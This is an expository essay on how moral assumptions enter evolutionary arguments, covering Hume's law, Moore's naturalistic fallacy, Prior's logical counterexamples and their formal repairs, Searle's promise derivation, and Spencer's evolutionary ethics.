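# The naturalistic fallacy in evolutionary ethics: how moral assumptions enter factual claims

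## Evolutionary ethics and the step from facts to values

Evolutionary ethics is the use of evolutionary theory to explain morality, to justify moral claims, or to settle what morality is. It took shape in the decades after Charles Darwin's *The Descent of Man* (1871), which traced the human conscience to the social instincts of other animals. It has had a mixed reputation for most of its history, partly because its language helped to justify forced sterilisation in the early twentieth century, and partly because of a logical objection to its arguments. Biology, at least officially, consists of descriptive claims about how things are, while morality consists of normative claims about what is good, right or ought to be done. Writers on evolution have often started with descriptive claims and ended with normative ones, and critics have objected that this step relies on moral assumptions that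 the biology did not supply.

When an evolutionary argument moves from facts to values, it includes a moral premise. Sometimes the writer leaves that premise unstated, and sometimes it is part of the meaning of a word that seems purely descriptive, such as "superior". These two cases are easy to confuse, but the error occurs at a different step in each.

### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits spread or disappear because the individuals that carry them survive and reproduce at different rates. In the textbook chapter *Evolutionary Ethics*, Michael Klenk compares it with dog breeding. A breeder who lets only docile dogs mate will get more docile dogs over the generations. In nature nobody chooses, but climate, food, predators and rivals make some individuals more likely than others to leave offspring, and the traits of those individuals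 become more common. Fitness means expected success in surviving and reproducing, and does not imply merit. A parasitic worm that blinds the people it infects may have high fitness. Readers can mistake "survival of the fittest" for a claim about merit, a misreading that the philosopher G. E. Moore (1903) corrected in *Principia Ethica*. The fittest are only the fittest to survive, not the fittest to serve a good purpose. He pointed out that if the earth gradually cooled, natural selection might well replace us with a species that we think infinitely lower.

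### Three projects called evolutionary ethics

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* distinguishes three projects called evolutionary ethics. Descriptive evolutionary ethics explains where human moral capacities and feelings came from, such as our sense of fairness or our resentment of cheats. Prescriptive evolutionary ethics uses evolution to support or undermine particular moral claims. Some writers have used it to defend free-market capitalism or male-dominated societies, and others to attack the belief that humans have a dignity other animals lack. Evolutionary metaethics draws conclusions about what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true, such as the conclusion that there are no objective moral values.

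All of these projects can start from the same belief. Many people think, for example, that they have especially strict duties to their own relatives. A biologist may hypothesise that this belief stems partly from an evolved tendency to favour kin. Someone else may conclude that putting family first is therefore right, or that it is a mere prejudice. A third person may argue that selection would have given us the belief whether or not it was true, so we do not know it to be true. The biologist could be right even if the other two are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry states that no simple move leads from the explanatory project to either of the others.

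The step from facts to values looks simpler than it is because the word "morality" has two senses. In talk of "how morality evolved", it refers to things people do and feel, such as making moral judgements, feeling guilt and blaming one another. In the question "Does morality require us to make large sacrifices for distant strangers?", it refers to how we ought to live, and we could not answer that question by surveying existing moral codes, including our own. A sentence like "morality evolved because it promotes cooperation" is a hypothesis about morality in the first sense, but a reader who has the second sense in mind will take it as a claim about how we ought to live.

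### Hume's request

Discussions of the step from facts to values usually go back to a paragraph that David Hume published in 1740, in Book III, Part I of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. The paragraph closes a section in which Hume argues that people do not discover vice and virtue by reason alone. He reports that in every system of morality he has met, the author reasons for a while in the ordinary way, proving the existence of God or remarking on human affairs, in sentences built on "is" or "is not". Then every sentence suddenly contains an "ought" or an "ought not". Hume calls the change "imperceptible" but "of the last consequence", meaning of the greatest importance. He wants such authors to point out and explain the new relation that "ought" expresses, and to give a reason why it should follow from relations entirely different from it.

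Taken literally, that is a request for an explanation. But Hume adds that the deduction "seems altogether inconceivable", and many twentieth-century philosophers took him to be stating a law of logic. Hume's law, as it is known, is the thesis that no normative conclusion follows logically from purely descriptive premises. Philosophers dispute both whether the thesis is true and whether Hume held it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, some interpreters think he was making only a point about moral psychology, that nobody first gets the ideas of virtue and vice by reasoning alone, without feelings of approval and disapproval. On that reading, a person who already has these ideas may properly infer a moral conclusion from facts about how a character trait affects observers, as Hume himself often does.

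The same entry reports the philosopher Francis Snare's remark that if Hume meant to state a law of logic, he had to assume that no purely factual proposition is itself evaluative, which he never argues for. This matters for evolutionary arguments because, if some sentences that look factual do contain an evaluation, a reader who looks only for the word "ought" can miss where values enter the argument.

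We can grant Hume's request without settling what he thought about logic. In *Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?*, Oliver Curry (2006) gives the example that if you want to get to Grand Central Station, and the Number 4 train goes there, then you ought to take the Number 4 train. Without the wish to get there, the train's route doesn't imply that you ought to take it. In place of that wish, an argument from biology to morals needs a bridge premise, which is a premise about what is good, right or to be done. Moore sets much the same requirement in his preface, where he holds that evidence that we ought to do an action must include both truths about what the action will cause and truths about what is good in itself.

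### Three errors under one name

More than a century and a half after Hume objected to an inference, Moore objected to a definition. Moore held that "good" names a simple quality, as "yellow" does. A physicist can tell us which vibrations of light correspond to yellow, but the vibrations are not what we mean by the word, and we would never have looked for them if we had not first noticed the colour. Similarly, all good things may share some further property, and Moore thought ethics should find out which. He gave the name "naturalistic fallacy" to the mistake of supposing that identifying this property tells us what "good" means. His main argument that this is a mistake, the open-question argument, has had many critics, but the charge is clear enough without it.

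Moore's example is Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism. Bentham held that the right end of human action is the greatest happiness of everyone concerned, and some of his language suggests that by "right" he simply meant "conducive to the general happiness". If so, his principle is true by definition and he does not need to defend it. Moore objects that the definition gives no reason for the principle, and that it can still lead people to accept a false principle, because anyone who believes the definition will treat objections as confusion about words. He adds that this does not refute Bentham. General happiness may still be the right end, but the definition is not a reason to think so. The same caution applies to evolutionary arguments, whose critics sometimes write as if exposing a bad argument showed that its conclusion is false.

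Moore also brought the charge of naturalistic fallacy against philosophers who defined "good" by reference to a supernatural reality, and he wrote that he cared about the fallacy and not about its name. Writers have since used the name for different supposed mistakes, of which Curry found at least eight. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses it for deriving "ought" from "is", and the psychologist David Buss for the idea that whatever exists should exist. Curry defends the view that moral values come from evolved human passions, and he argues that none of the eight counts against it. He suggests asking anyone who alleges the naturalistic fallacy which one they mean, which is useful advice whether or not one accepts his view.

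Three errors account for most of what goes wrong in evolutionary ethics. The first is the definitional mistake Moore identified, as when a writer takes "good" to mean "more evolved". The second is inferring a moral conclusion without a normative premise, which a short summary in PhilPapers' *The Naturalistic Fallacy* calls the Humean form. The third is the appeal to nature, the argument that something is good because it is natural or bad because it is unnatural. Klenk gives two examples: that contraception is wrong because it prevents the natural outcome of intercourse, and that men should not do housework because it is not in their nature. The housework argument fails even before its moral step, because it is wrong about what is natural.

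Hume had already argued that virtue and vice cannot be distinguished by what is natural, in any of three senses of the word. If "natural" means "not miraculous", then vice is as natural as virtue. If it means "common", then heroic virtue is as unnatural as the worst brutality, because both are rare. If it means "not artificial", then neither virtuous nor vicious actions are natural, because people perform both with some design in mind.

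These errors can occur separately. Someone who argues "good means more evolved; cooperation is more evolved than conflict; so cooperation is good" has made a valid inference from a faulty definition. Someone who argues from the stated premise that everything natural is good has not hidden a moral assumption, but that premise needs a defence and is unlikely to get one. In common use, "naturalistic fallacy" now covers any step from "is" to "ought", so readers can rarely tell from the label alone which fault to look for.

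### When the bridge premise is missing

Someone might argue that male aggression is acceptable because it helped our male ancestors reproduce. (Curry's list of spurious uses of evolution includes a very similar argument about male promiscuity.) The premise is a claim about what a kind of behaviour once did for fitness, and nothing in the argument connects it to the conclusion that the behaviour is acceptable.

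The shortest premise that would connect the factual claim to the moral conclusion is "whatever behaviour helped our ancestors reproduce is acceptable". Adding it makes the argument valid but also makes its weakness easy to see, because the same premise would permit theft, rape or the killing of a rival's children wherever these helped our ancestors reproduce. Few people who find the original argument persuasive would accept this premise.

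A defender might have meant something milder, that nobody deserves blame for what they cannot help. This is a far better bridge premise, but it requires a different fact, that men today cannot control their aggression. A reproductive advantage in the distant past does not establish that. Klenk describes how an argument of this kind can succeed. Take the rule that people are to blame for giving offence if they could have done otherwise. Peter has offended some people with foul language, and it turns out that he has Tourette syndrome. Because of his condition, the rule does not count against him, but his condition gives no support to the rule itself. Facts about evolved psychology might be used in a similar way, so writing out the bridge premise can help the biologist as much as the critic by showing both of them which facts would be worth having.

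### When the value is inside the premise

The other form is harder to catch because a reader looking for missing premises will find none. In this form, the argument is that dominant males are superior and the superior should lead, so dominant males should lead. This is valid, and unlike in the argument about aggression, the normative premise is explicit.

The fault is in the word "superior", and the way to bring it out is neutral restatement: rewrite the argument with each suspect word replaced by its technical definition, then see whether the moral conclusion still follows. In the study of animal behaviour a dominant male is, roughly, one to whom other males usually give way in contests over food or mates. "Superior" has no such definition, so one has to ask what the evidence behind it was. Suppose it was a count of offspring. The argument now reads:

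1. Males to whom other males usually give way leave more offspring, on average.
2. The superior should lead.
3. So males to whom other males usually give way should lead.

The conclusion no longer follows, because the first line is no longer about superiority. The writer could change the second line to match, as "those who leave more offspring should lead", but then it is hard to see why anyone should accept it. Alternatively, the writer could keep the ordinary meaning of "superior", something like better in judgement or character, but would then need evidence that dominant males are better in that respect, which a count of offspring does not provide. The original argument seemed to work because it used "superior" in both senses.

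The argument about aggression changes very little under the same check. "Aggression" becomes "attacks on and threats against others of the same species", and "helped our male ancestors reproduce" becomes "raised their fitness". The conclusion still does not follow. The premise was already descriptive, so any permission to be aggressive has to come from somewhere else.

Moore in effect restated the word "healthy" in neutral terms. Some books of his time argued that genius is abnormal and therefore diseased, and hinted that society ought not to encourage it. Moore replied that "disease" ordinarily implies something bad, but in purely natural terms it can only mean a departure from the normal. Genius like Shakespeare's is certainly abnormal, but to conclude from this that it is bad, one has to bring back the ordinary meaning of "disease".

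In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), a case Klenk recounts, the United States Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck without her consent, on a finding that she was the probable parent of "socially inadequate offspring". The phrase reads like a medical forecast, but its only factual content is a prediction that her children would have certain conditions or abilities. Calling such children inadequate is a value judgement, and the claim that a state may operate on a woman to prevent their birth is another. Klenk identifies an unstated assumption in the court's reasoning, that people it counted as unproductive have fewer rights than others.

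Restating a claim in neutral terms has limits as a check. Some words have no agreed technical definition, and a definition can itself reflect a choice of values. As with Bentham, a conclusion isn't false just because it fails the check.

Several features of scientific writing help to hide a loaded premise. Biologists have given exact meanings to ordinary words such as "fitness", "dominance" and "altruism", so a reader who meets "superior" in the same paragraph will suppose that it has one too. The evidence is often good, and a reader who finds the counts of offspring correct may accept the whole sentence, although the counts support only its factual half. Objecting to the other half then looks like disputing the data. Hume told readers to watch for the change from "is" to "ought", but here that change never appears, because the evaluation is itself stated with "is". The writer may not notice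 the evaluation either. Moore thought this had happened to Herbert Spencer, the most popular evolutionary moralist of the Victorian age, who argued at length that some conduct is "more evolved" and then believed he had proved it better.

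## Whether moral conclusions can follow from facts alone

A critic who asks an evolutionary moralist for the missing moral premise is relying on Hume's law. If the law is false, there may be no missing premise. A critic who objects to defining "good" as "more evolved" is usually relying on Moore's open-question argument, which many philosophers think fails. So it is worth checking how much of each principle survives the objections before using it against Spencer or his successors.

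An argument is valid when its conclusion could not be false if its premises were true. The usual defence of Hume's law relies on the old idea that the conclusion of a valid argument contains only what is already in the premises, so "ought" cannot appear in the conclusion if it is missing from the premises. This is correct for the syllogisms that Hume probably had in mind, because the conclusion of a valid syllogism contains no term that its premises lack, as the philosopher Charles Pigden pointed out in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics* (1989). But many valid arguments are not syllogisms. The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior, who had defended Hume's law in a 1949 book, used some of them to attack it in 1960.

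### Prior's dilemma

Prior's best-known example begins with a plain fact:

1. Tea-drinking is common in England.
2. So either tea-drinking is common in England, or else all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This is valid by a standard rule of logic: if a sentence is true, then so is any "either-or" sentence that has it as one half. Is the conclusion a moral claim? If it is, a moral claim follows from a fact about tea, and Hume's law is false. Suppose instead that it is not, perhaps because it doesn't tell anyone to shoot anybody. Then we may use it as a non-moral premise in another valid argument:

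1. Tea-drinking is not common in England.
2. Either tea-drinking is common in England, or else all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
3. So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This conclusion is certainly moral, and on the present supposition neither premise is. Hume's law therefore fails however we classify the either-or sentence.

A biological version of Prior's argument could start from the fact that infanticide raised male fitness in a species and conclude that either infanticide raised male fitness in that species or infanticide is permissible. Nobody would change their mind about infanticide on hearing this. To conclude that infanticide is permissible, we would have to add that it did not raise male fitness, which contradicts the fact we started from. This suggests that Prior found a fault in the wording of Hume's law, not a way to derive moral conclusions from biology.

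This is only a suspicion, though, and Prior had other examples. From the premise that no man is over twenty feet tall, it follows that there is no man over twenty feet tall who ought to sit in an ordinary chair. From the premise that undertakers are church officers, it follows that if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be too. A defender of Hume's law must restate it to handle all these examples and prove that the restated law has no counterexamples.

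### The repairs by Pigden and Schurz

Pigden observed that the moral words in Prior's conclusions make no difference to whether the inferences are valid. From the fact that tea-drinking is common in England, we can just as validly infer that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs, but it would be odd to say that we had learned something about hedgehogs. Pigden calls an expression in the conclusion of a valid argument vacuous if we can replace it, throughout the conclusion, with any other expression of the same grammatical type and the argument remains valid. He then proves that, in standard logic, any non-logical expression that appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises is vacuous. Hume's law becomes the claim that no non-vacuous "ought" follows from an "is".

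This deals with both halves of the dilemma. The "ought" is vacuous in the argument that has the either-or sentence as its conclusion. It is not vacuous in the argument that uses that sentence as a premise, so that argument has a moral premise. If we changed the premise to end "or else all New Zealanders are hedgehogs", it would no longer follow that they ought to be shot.

But Pigden's proof covers only words whose meaning logic leaves open, such as "hedgehog", and not logical words like "not" and "all". Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, treats "ought" as a logical word and has theorems about it, such as that no action is both obligatory and forbidden. Because a theorem follows from any premises, these theorems follow from purely factual ones, and their "oughts" are not vacuous. Pigden replies that deontic logic is not genuine logic, which people who work on it would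 find hard to accept.

Gerhard Schurz, in a 1997 book, accepts deontic logic and reaches a similar result by another route. Pigden explains the difference in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law*. Schurz keeps the word "ought" and replaces what comes after it. He proves that if a conclusion about what ought to be done follows from premises that do not contain "ought", we can substitute any other predicates for the ones governed by "ought" and the argument will remain valid. The fact about tea that yields "or else we ought to shoot all New Zealanders" also yields "or else we ought to pamper all New Zealanders". Such a conclusion never favours one action over its opposite, so it can't help anyone decide what to do.

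Schurz's main proof covers logics without bridge principles, which are general principles that relate what ought to be the case to what is or can be the case. The most plausible bridge principle is that "ought" implies "can". If this is a truth of logic, then "nobody can do this" implies that nobody is obliged to do it, which looks like a normative conclusion from a factual premise. Schurz found that adding this principle, together with the principle that whatever is necessary ought to be the case, gives only trivial results, because we can derive that something ought to be so only where we can also derive that it is so. Even if biologists established that some behaviour was strictly unavoidable, it would follow only that people ought to do what they were going to do anyway.

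In *Is, Ought, and Cut*, Gratzl and Pavlović (2023) have since proved a related theorem that, for a range of deontic logics, purely normative conclusions follow only trivially from purely descriptive premises. The theorem doesn't cover mixed conclusions, such as "if you borrowed it, you ought to return it", though many of the moral rules people use are mixed. In *Two Versions of Hume's Law*, Campbell Brown argues that the law is ambiguous, and that Prior refuted a strong reading of it but that a weaker reading is true.

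### Russell's barrier theorem

In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, the philosopher Gillian Russell classifies sentences by what makes them true rather than by the words they contain. She starts from the usual truth conditions for "ought" in deontic logic, which rely on possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could be. Some of these worlds count as ideal, or "superb" in Russell's term. An action is obligatory if people do it in every ideal world, and permissible if they do it in at least one. A model specifies a set of possible worlds, what is true in each, which one is actual, and which are ideal.

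If we change only which worlds in the model count as ideal, "Tea-drinking is common in England" keeps its truth value, because it depends only on what people drink in the actual world. But if "All New Zealanders ought to be shot" is true, it becomes false once we count as ideal a world in which a New Zealander goes unharmed. Russell calls a sentence normative if such a change can turn it from true to false in at least one model, and descriptive if no such change can do so in any model. She applies the same test to a set of premises taken together.

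In these terms, her version of Hume's law is as follows:

*If the premises are descriptive and the conclusion is normative, then the premises do not entail the conclusion, unless, in every model where the premises are true, the conclusion is true whichever worlds we count as ideal.*

To prove this, suppose the "unless" clause does not apply. Then there is a model in which the premises are true, and a change of ideal worlds that makes the conclusion false. Because the premises are descriptive, they are still true after the change. The changed model therefore has true premises and a false conclusion, so the argument is invalid.

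The premise "infanticide raised male fitness in this species" does not entail the conclusion "infanticide is permissible". The premise is descriptive because it is about how many offspring certain males left, so changing which possible worlds count as ideal cannot make it false. The conclusion is normative because such a change can make it false. In a model where the premise is true and infanticide occurs in some possible worlds but not others, infanticide is permissible if at least one ideal world contains it. If only worlds without infanticide count as ideal, the conclusion is false, although the males left exactly as many offspring as before. The "unless" clause does not change this, because the second choice of ideal worlds makes the conclusion false while the premise remains true.

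If we add the bridge premise "whatever raised male fitness is permissible", the argument becomes valid, and the theorem is no objection to it. The change of ideal worlds that made the conclusion false also makes the bridge premise false, so the premises taken together are now normative. The number of offspring supports the permission only when combined with a rule about what such numbers permit.

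The theorem is also consistent with Prior's examples. His either-or sentence is normative, because in a model where tea-drinking is rare its truth depends on the ideal worlds. The argument that concludes with this sentence falls under the "unless" clause, because wherever tea-drinking is common, the sentence is true whatever the ideal worlds are like. The theorem does not apply to the argument that uses the sentence as a premise, because that argument has a normative premise. The theorems of deontic logic, which were a problem for Pigden's account, are true in every model, so they are not normative on Russell's definition.

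The "unless" clause also covers "ought implies can". If no possible world contains an action, no choice of ideal worlds can make that action obligatory. This exception could matter in evolutionary ethics because a writer may say that human nature makes some moral demand impossible to meet. If that were literally true, the demand would not apply. But an evolved tendency to favour one's relatives does not make it impossible to act otherwise. People sometimes do, and there are possible worlds in which they do so far more often.

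Unlike Schurz, Russell can state her result without an agreed list of normative words. She counts this as an advantage, since people who disagree about Hume's law often disagree about which words are normative. But her theorem does not identify loaded words. In her formal language, the simplest sentences are letters, and their truth never depends on which worlds are ideal. Anyone who translated "dominant males are superior" as one of these letters would be assuming that it is descriptive. We still have to decide before translating whether "superior" means having more offspring or having more merit, and restating the sentence in neutral terms is one way to do so.

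### Searle's derivation from a promise

All these proofs are about what follows by logic alone, which is less than what follows from the meanings of words. Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* illustrates the difference with the inference from "Fritz is a bachelor" to "Fritz has no wife". Logic alone doesn't license it, because logic places no restriction on what "bachelor" means. With the definition of "bachelor" added, it is valid. So facts might still entail duties by way of a definition, and John Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, offered what he took to be an example:

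1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. So Jones undertook an obligation to pay him.
4. So Jones has an obligation to pay him.
5. So Jones ought to pay him.

Searle admits that these steps need additional premises, but he claims that none of them is a value judgement. The step from the words to the promise needs the fact that uttering those English words under certain conditions is making a promise, and the fact that those conditions held. Jones was conscious and serious, understood what he was saying, and was not acting in a play. The step from the promise to the undertaking needs only the definition of promising as placing oneself under an obligation.

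The last two steps hold only if other things are equal. Smith might have released Jones from the obligation, or Jones might have a more pressing duty elsewhere. A critic may suspect that "other things being equal" conceals a value judgement. Searle replies that the condition is satisfied as long as nobody can in fact give a reason why Jones should not pay. If somebody gives one, we may have to evaluate it, but in many cases nobody can give one. If the critic is still not satisfied, we can move the phrase into the conclusion, so that it reads "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay". This is still an "ought", and unlike the advice to take the Number 4 train to Grand Central, it doesn't depend on what Jones wants.

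Antony Flew (1964), in *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, replied that the commitment enters with the word "promise". An observer can report that Jones uttered certain words, and that people who accept the institution of promising would say he had promised, but nothing follows from this about what Jones ought to do. An observer who says without reservation that Jones promised, and means that he is now bound, has accepted the institution and its rules. Flew compared "promise" to words like "infidel" and "apostate", which have factual conditions for their use, but which people who reject the norms behind them will avoid or mark as other people's words. He granted that refusing to commit oneself in this way to promising would be perverse, since no tolerable society could do without it.

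Searle anticipated a similar objection. He imagines an anthropologist who goes through the same steps but puts "what they call" before each moral word, and who concludes only that, according to them, Jones ought to pay. In Searle's view this is a different argument, and its failure to reach an "ought" does not show that the original fails. He also thinks critics confuse the question of whether we should have the institution of promising, which is asked from outside the institution, with the question of whether one ought to keep a promise, which is asked within it. He finds the second question as empty as asking whether triangles have three sides.

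Flew's side is easier to see with a less attractive institution, such as duelling. Under a duelling code, certain words count as an insult to a gentleman's honour, and a gentleman so insulted is by definition bound to issue a challenge. We can establish that the words were spoken, and that both men were sober and knew the code. The argument then works as well as Searle's, but few of us would conclude that the gentleman ought to fight. We would say only that the code requires it. We do conclude that people ought to keep their promises, because we think promising is an institution worth having, and that is a value judgement, however easy it is to accept.

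Even if Searle is right, his example does little to help evolutionary ethics. His derivation starts from something a person did in order to take on an obligation, and leaving more offspring than one's rivals is not such an act. A similar biological argument would need a word that is tied to obligation as closely as "promise" is, but that applies purely because of facts about fitness. Flew's objection would apply to any such word.

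### Moore's open question

Moore thought he could rule out any definition of "good" in natural terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) describes two slightly different versions of his argument. Suppose that "good" just means "pleasant". In the first version, "pleasure is good" would then be as uninformative as "pleasure is pleasure", but people who say it mean to assert something that others could dispute. In the second, "this is pleasant but not good" would be a contradiction, like "this bachelor is married", but it does not seem to be one. Whether something pleasant is good remains an open question, and Moore thought the same was true for any other natural property. A person can agree that some form of conduct is highly evolved and still sensibly ask whether it is good.

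Some critics object that the argument tests only one definition at a time, so an untested one may be correct. This is true, but the objection weakens as more of the leading definitions fail for what looks like the same reason.

William Frankena raised a more serious objection in 1939, arguing that Moore begs the question. Defining "good" by a natural term is a mistake only if the two differ in meaning, which Moore's opponents deny. Someone who believes that "good" means "pleasant" will take "pleasure is good" to be true by definition, and will think that the question of whether pleasure is good only seems open. So we cannot show that anyone has committed the naturalistic fallacy, in Moore's sense, until we have shown on other grounds that their definition is wrong.

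Moore answered that "pleasure is good" does not look like a definition. But a correct definition need not look like one at first. If it did, no analysis of a concept could teach us anything, a problem called the paradox of analysis. Perhaps we use the word "good" competently without fully understanding it. Moore's defenders reply that when we accept a correct analysis, we eventually see that it only spells out what we meant. This doesn't seem to happen with "good". Even people convinced that only pleasure is good can reflect on the two concepts as long as they like and still regard that claim as a substantive opinion.

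Another objection, influential since the 1970s, is that Moore is right about meaning but that nothing follows about goodness itself. The word "water" does not mean "H2O". People used the word for centuries without knowing water's chemical composition, and they could have asked whether water was H2O without misunderstanding the word. But chemists discovered by experiment that water is H2O. Goodness might likewise turn out to be a natural property, even though no natural expression has the same meaning as "good".

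According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore's defenders have two main replies. Derek Parfit argued that the idea of water leaves a gap for chemistry to fill, because water is whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers. He thought the idea of goodness leaves no such gap, because being good isn't a matter of having whatever property plays some explanatory role. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons asked readers to imagine two worlds in which different properties explain how people use the word "good". If "good" worked like "water", speakers from the two worlds would be talking about different things when one called an action good and the other denied it, yet they seem to be disagreeing. Philosophers have not settled whether these replies succeed.

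Before he turned against Hume's law, Prior had already concluded that Moore's argument exposes an inconsistency in some naturalists but does not disprove naturalism. That seems about right for evolutionary ethics. A writer can't define "good" as "more evolved" and then present "more evolved conduct is good" as an important discovery, because under that definition it means only that more evolved conduct is more evolved. If the writer claims instead that goodness is identical with being more evolved, as water is with H2O, Moore's argument may not refute the claim, but the writer needs evidence for it. Chemists could show that the composition of water explains how it freezes, boils and dissolves salt. Evidence that a form of conduct evolved late or spread widely does not show in any comparable way that its goodness consists in having done so.

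### What Hume's law leaves open

Hume's law does not show that values are not facts, or that they are facts of some peculiar kind, though many philosophers have thought it does. Charles Pigden illustrates this with hedgehogs. Conclusions about hedgehogs cannot be derived from premises that don't mention them, but nobody infers that hedgehogs stand outside the natural order. *Barriers to Entailment* (Pigden 2025), a review of Russell's 2023 book of the same name, makes the same point about her theorem. Russell proves Hume's law as one of a family of barriers. Another is that claims about particular things do not entail claims about everything of that kind. Burgess and Maclean, two of the Cambridge spies, fled to Russia, but it does not follow that all the Cambridge spies did. Blunt and Cairncross, for example, did not flee there. Claims about the past also do not entail claims about the future.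 We don't conclude from these barriers that generalisations and predictions are not factual, so Hume's law gives us no reason to conclude it about moral claims.

Pigden has no reason to defend moral facts, since he believes that all simple, positive moral judgements are false. He was less comfortable with Schurz's version of the law because it rests on special features of "ought", which someone might explain by saying that moral judgements express attitudes or prescriptions rather than state facts. Russell's version avoids this problem because the same proof works for sentences unrelated to morality.

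The law is also compatible with the common view that two situations cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way. Even if the non-moral facts about an act of cruelty necessarily make it wrong, the statement linking those facts to its wrongness is not a truth of logic, so a valid argument must include it as a premise.

Hume's law also allows facts to make a great difference to what we ought to do. In Prior's example about undertakers, anyone who already holds that church officers ought to be reverent can conclude that undertakers ought to be reverent from the fact that they are church officers. Evolutionary facts can have a similar role. Suppose we accept that one ought not to cause needless pain to any creature that can feel it. If comparisons between the nervous systems of related species showed that crabs can feel pain, we would have duties to crabs that we had not recognised.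 The biology would show us that the principle about pain applies to crabs, but the moral content would come from the principle.

### Inferences that are reasonable without being deductive

Most reasoning outside mathematics is not deductively valid, and the theorems don't establish whether it is any good. Scientists infer general laws from a limited number of observations that do not entail them. Magnus and Mandle (2014), in *What kind of is-ought gap is there*, ask why we should not reason from "is" to "ought" in a similar way. Suppose someone says that we ought to go on a picnic because the weather is gorgeous. We can treat this as a deductive argument with an unstated premise, such as that nice weather is a reason for a picnic. Or we can treat it as a non-deductive inference that needs no further premise, because nice weather regularly goes with good conditions for a picnic. Magnus and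 Mandle hold that neither logic nor metaphysics obliges us to choose one description over the other, and that the choice is practical.

Magnus and Mandle disagree with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered the argument that Jack is in great pain, you could easily help him, and therefore you have a duty to help. Dworkin held that if this is a good argument, something with moral force must make it so, either a hidden premise or an assumption about what counts as good moral reasoning. The argument could not be a generalisation from past cases, he said, because we would have to assume that you had duties in those cases. Magnus and Mandle answer that scientists make other kinds of non-deductive inference. For instance, scientists infer that electrons exist without generalising from electrons they have already observed.

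This is a fair reply to Dworkin's argument about generalisation, but the step still needs to be justified. Magnus and Mandle illustrate this need with an example from the philosopher of science John Norton. A chemist can infer the melting point of bismuth in general from a single sample, but can't do the same for wax, because bismuth is an element whose samples are alike in the relevant way, while wax is a mixture that varies from one sample to another. Whether the inference is good depends on a fact about the material, and Norton recommends stating such facts openly so that people can check them.

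Someone might infer from infanticide's effect on male fitness that it is permissible, and say that the inference was never meant to be deductive. We can then ask what makes fitness a guide to permissibility, as we would ask the chemist why wax should behave like bismuth. We would struggle to answer. With Jack the answer is easy, because almost everyone agrees that another person's pain is a reason to help. Both inferences rely on a moral assumption that needs support, even if we call it a rule of inference and not a premise. The historian of science Robert Richards has defended evolutionary ethics by proposing rules of this sort, and they need the same scrutiny.

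Some philosophers now go further than Magnus and Mandle and argue that we can know moral conclusions by inferring them from wholly non-moral premises. *Against inferential moral knowledge*, a recent defence of Hume's law, argues that we have good reasons to remain pessimistic about such accounts. The dispute is about knowledge and reasonable belief, so neither Prior's examples nor the theorems will settle it, and each proposed inference has to be judged separately.

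If a deductive argument from evolution to a substantive duty is valid and its premises don't contradict one another, those premises contain normative content. A duty is substantive here if it favours one course of action over its opposite and people could fail to carry it out. The normative content may be in a bridge premise, in a definition, or in a word like "promise" or "superior" that a reader has accepted without reservation. Once we find it, we know which claim needs a defence that biology alone cannot provide.

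## Treating "more evolved" as "better": Spencer and his critics

The word "evolved" can bring a value judgment into an argument just as "superior" does, but readers are less likely to notice it. It can describe a sequence, as when we say that whales evolved from land mammals. It can also give a rank, as when people call a chimpanzee more evolved than a frog. Living frogs and chimpanzees have been evolving for the same length of time since their common ancestor, so descent alone doesn't rank one above the other. Anyone who ranks living species has to choose a criterion, such as complexity, intelligence or resemblance to ourselves. The choice may be reasonable, but it does not follow from the theory of descent. Once species are ranked this way, "later" can seem to mean "higher", which is already close in meaning to "better".

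Spencer built a moral theory on a ladder of this kind in *The Data of Ethics* (1879). The book opens the last part of a series on biology, psychology, sociology and morals, and he published it out of order because he feared his health would fail before he reached the end. He wanted to give right and wrong a scientific basis. Moral rules were losing the authority they had when people believed God had issued them, and he expected disaster if the old system decayed before a fitter one had developed.

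### How conduct "gains ethical sanction"

Spencer defines conduct as acts adjusted to ends. This excludes the movements of an epileptic in a fit, which have no purpose, but includes many acts that nobody judges morally. It usually doesn't matter whether someone walks to a waterfall or along the shore. It begins to matter if a companion has never seen the waterfall, and it matters very much if the longer walk would mean missing an appointment on which a life depends. Because moral conduct shades into the rest of conduct, he concludes that we can understand it only as part of the conduct of all living things.

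He then compares animals by how well they adjust acts to ends. An infusorium, a microscopic water creature, swims at random until it meets food or something eats it. A cod finds food only at short range, and must spawn a million eggs for two to reach breeding age. An elephant finds food at a distance, cools itself in rivers, brushes off flies with a branch and warns the herd of danger. Better adjustment generally lengthens life, but an oyster may outlive a cuttlefish while doing far less. He therefore estimates the amount of life by multiplying its length by its "breadth", roughly how much activity goes on at any one time.

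Spencer argues that conduct also evolves by doing more for the young, from fish that guard their eggs to humans who educate their children for years. Finally, he considers how conduct affects other creatures. A hawk, for example, can feed its brood only by killing small birds. Spencer reasons that such conduct leaves room for improvement, because there would be more life in total if each creature could achieve its ends without preventing others from achieving theirs, and more still if they helped one another. He concludes that conduct can reach the limit of its evolution only in permanently peaceful societies.

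At the end of the second chapter, Spencer concludes that ethics is about the form that conduct takes in the last stages of its evolution. He says the "highest type of being" displays those stages when growing numbers force it to live closely with its fellows. In his view, conduct "gains ethical sanction", or moral approval, as it becomes less warlike and more cooperative. He calls these results implications of the evolution hypothesis.

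### Where rank replaces sequence

Establishing an evolutionary sequence requires comparing ancestors with their descendants. Spencer mostly compares living species, and then living human societies, which he arranges from "savage" to "civilized" and sorts into lower and higher races. At best, these comparisons show that some creatures do more things than others, or do them more effectively, but not which came first.

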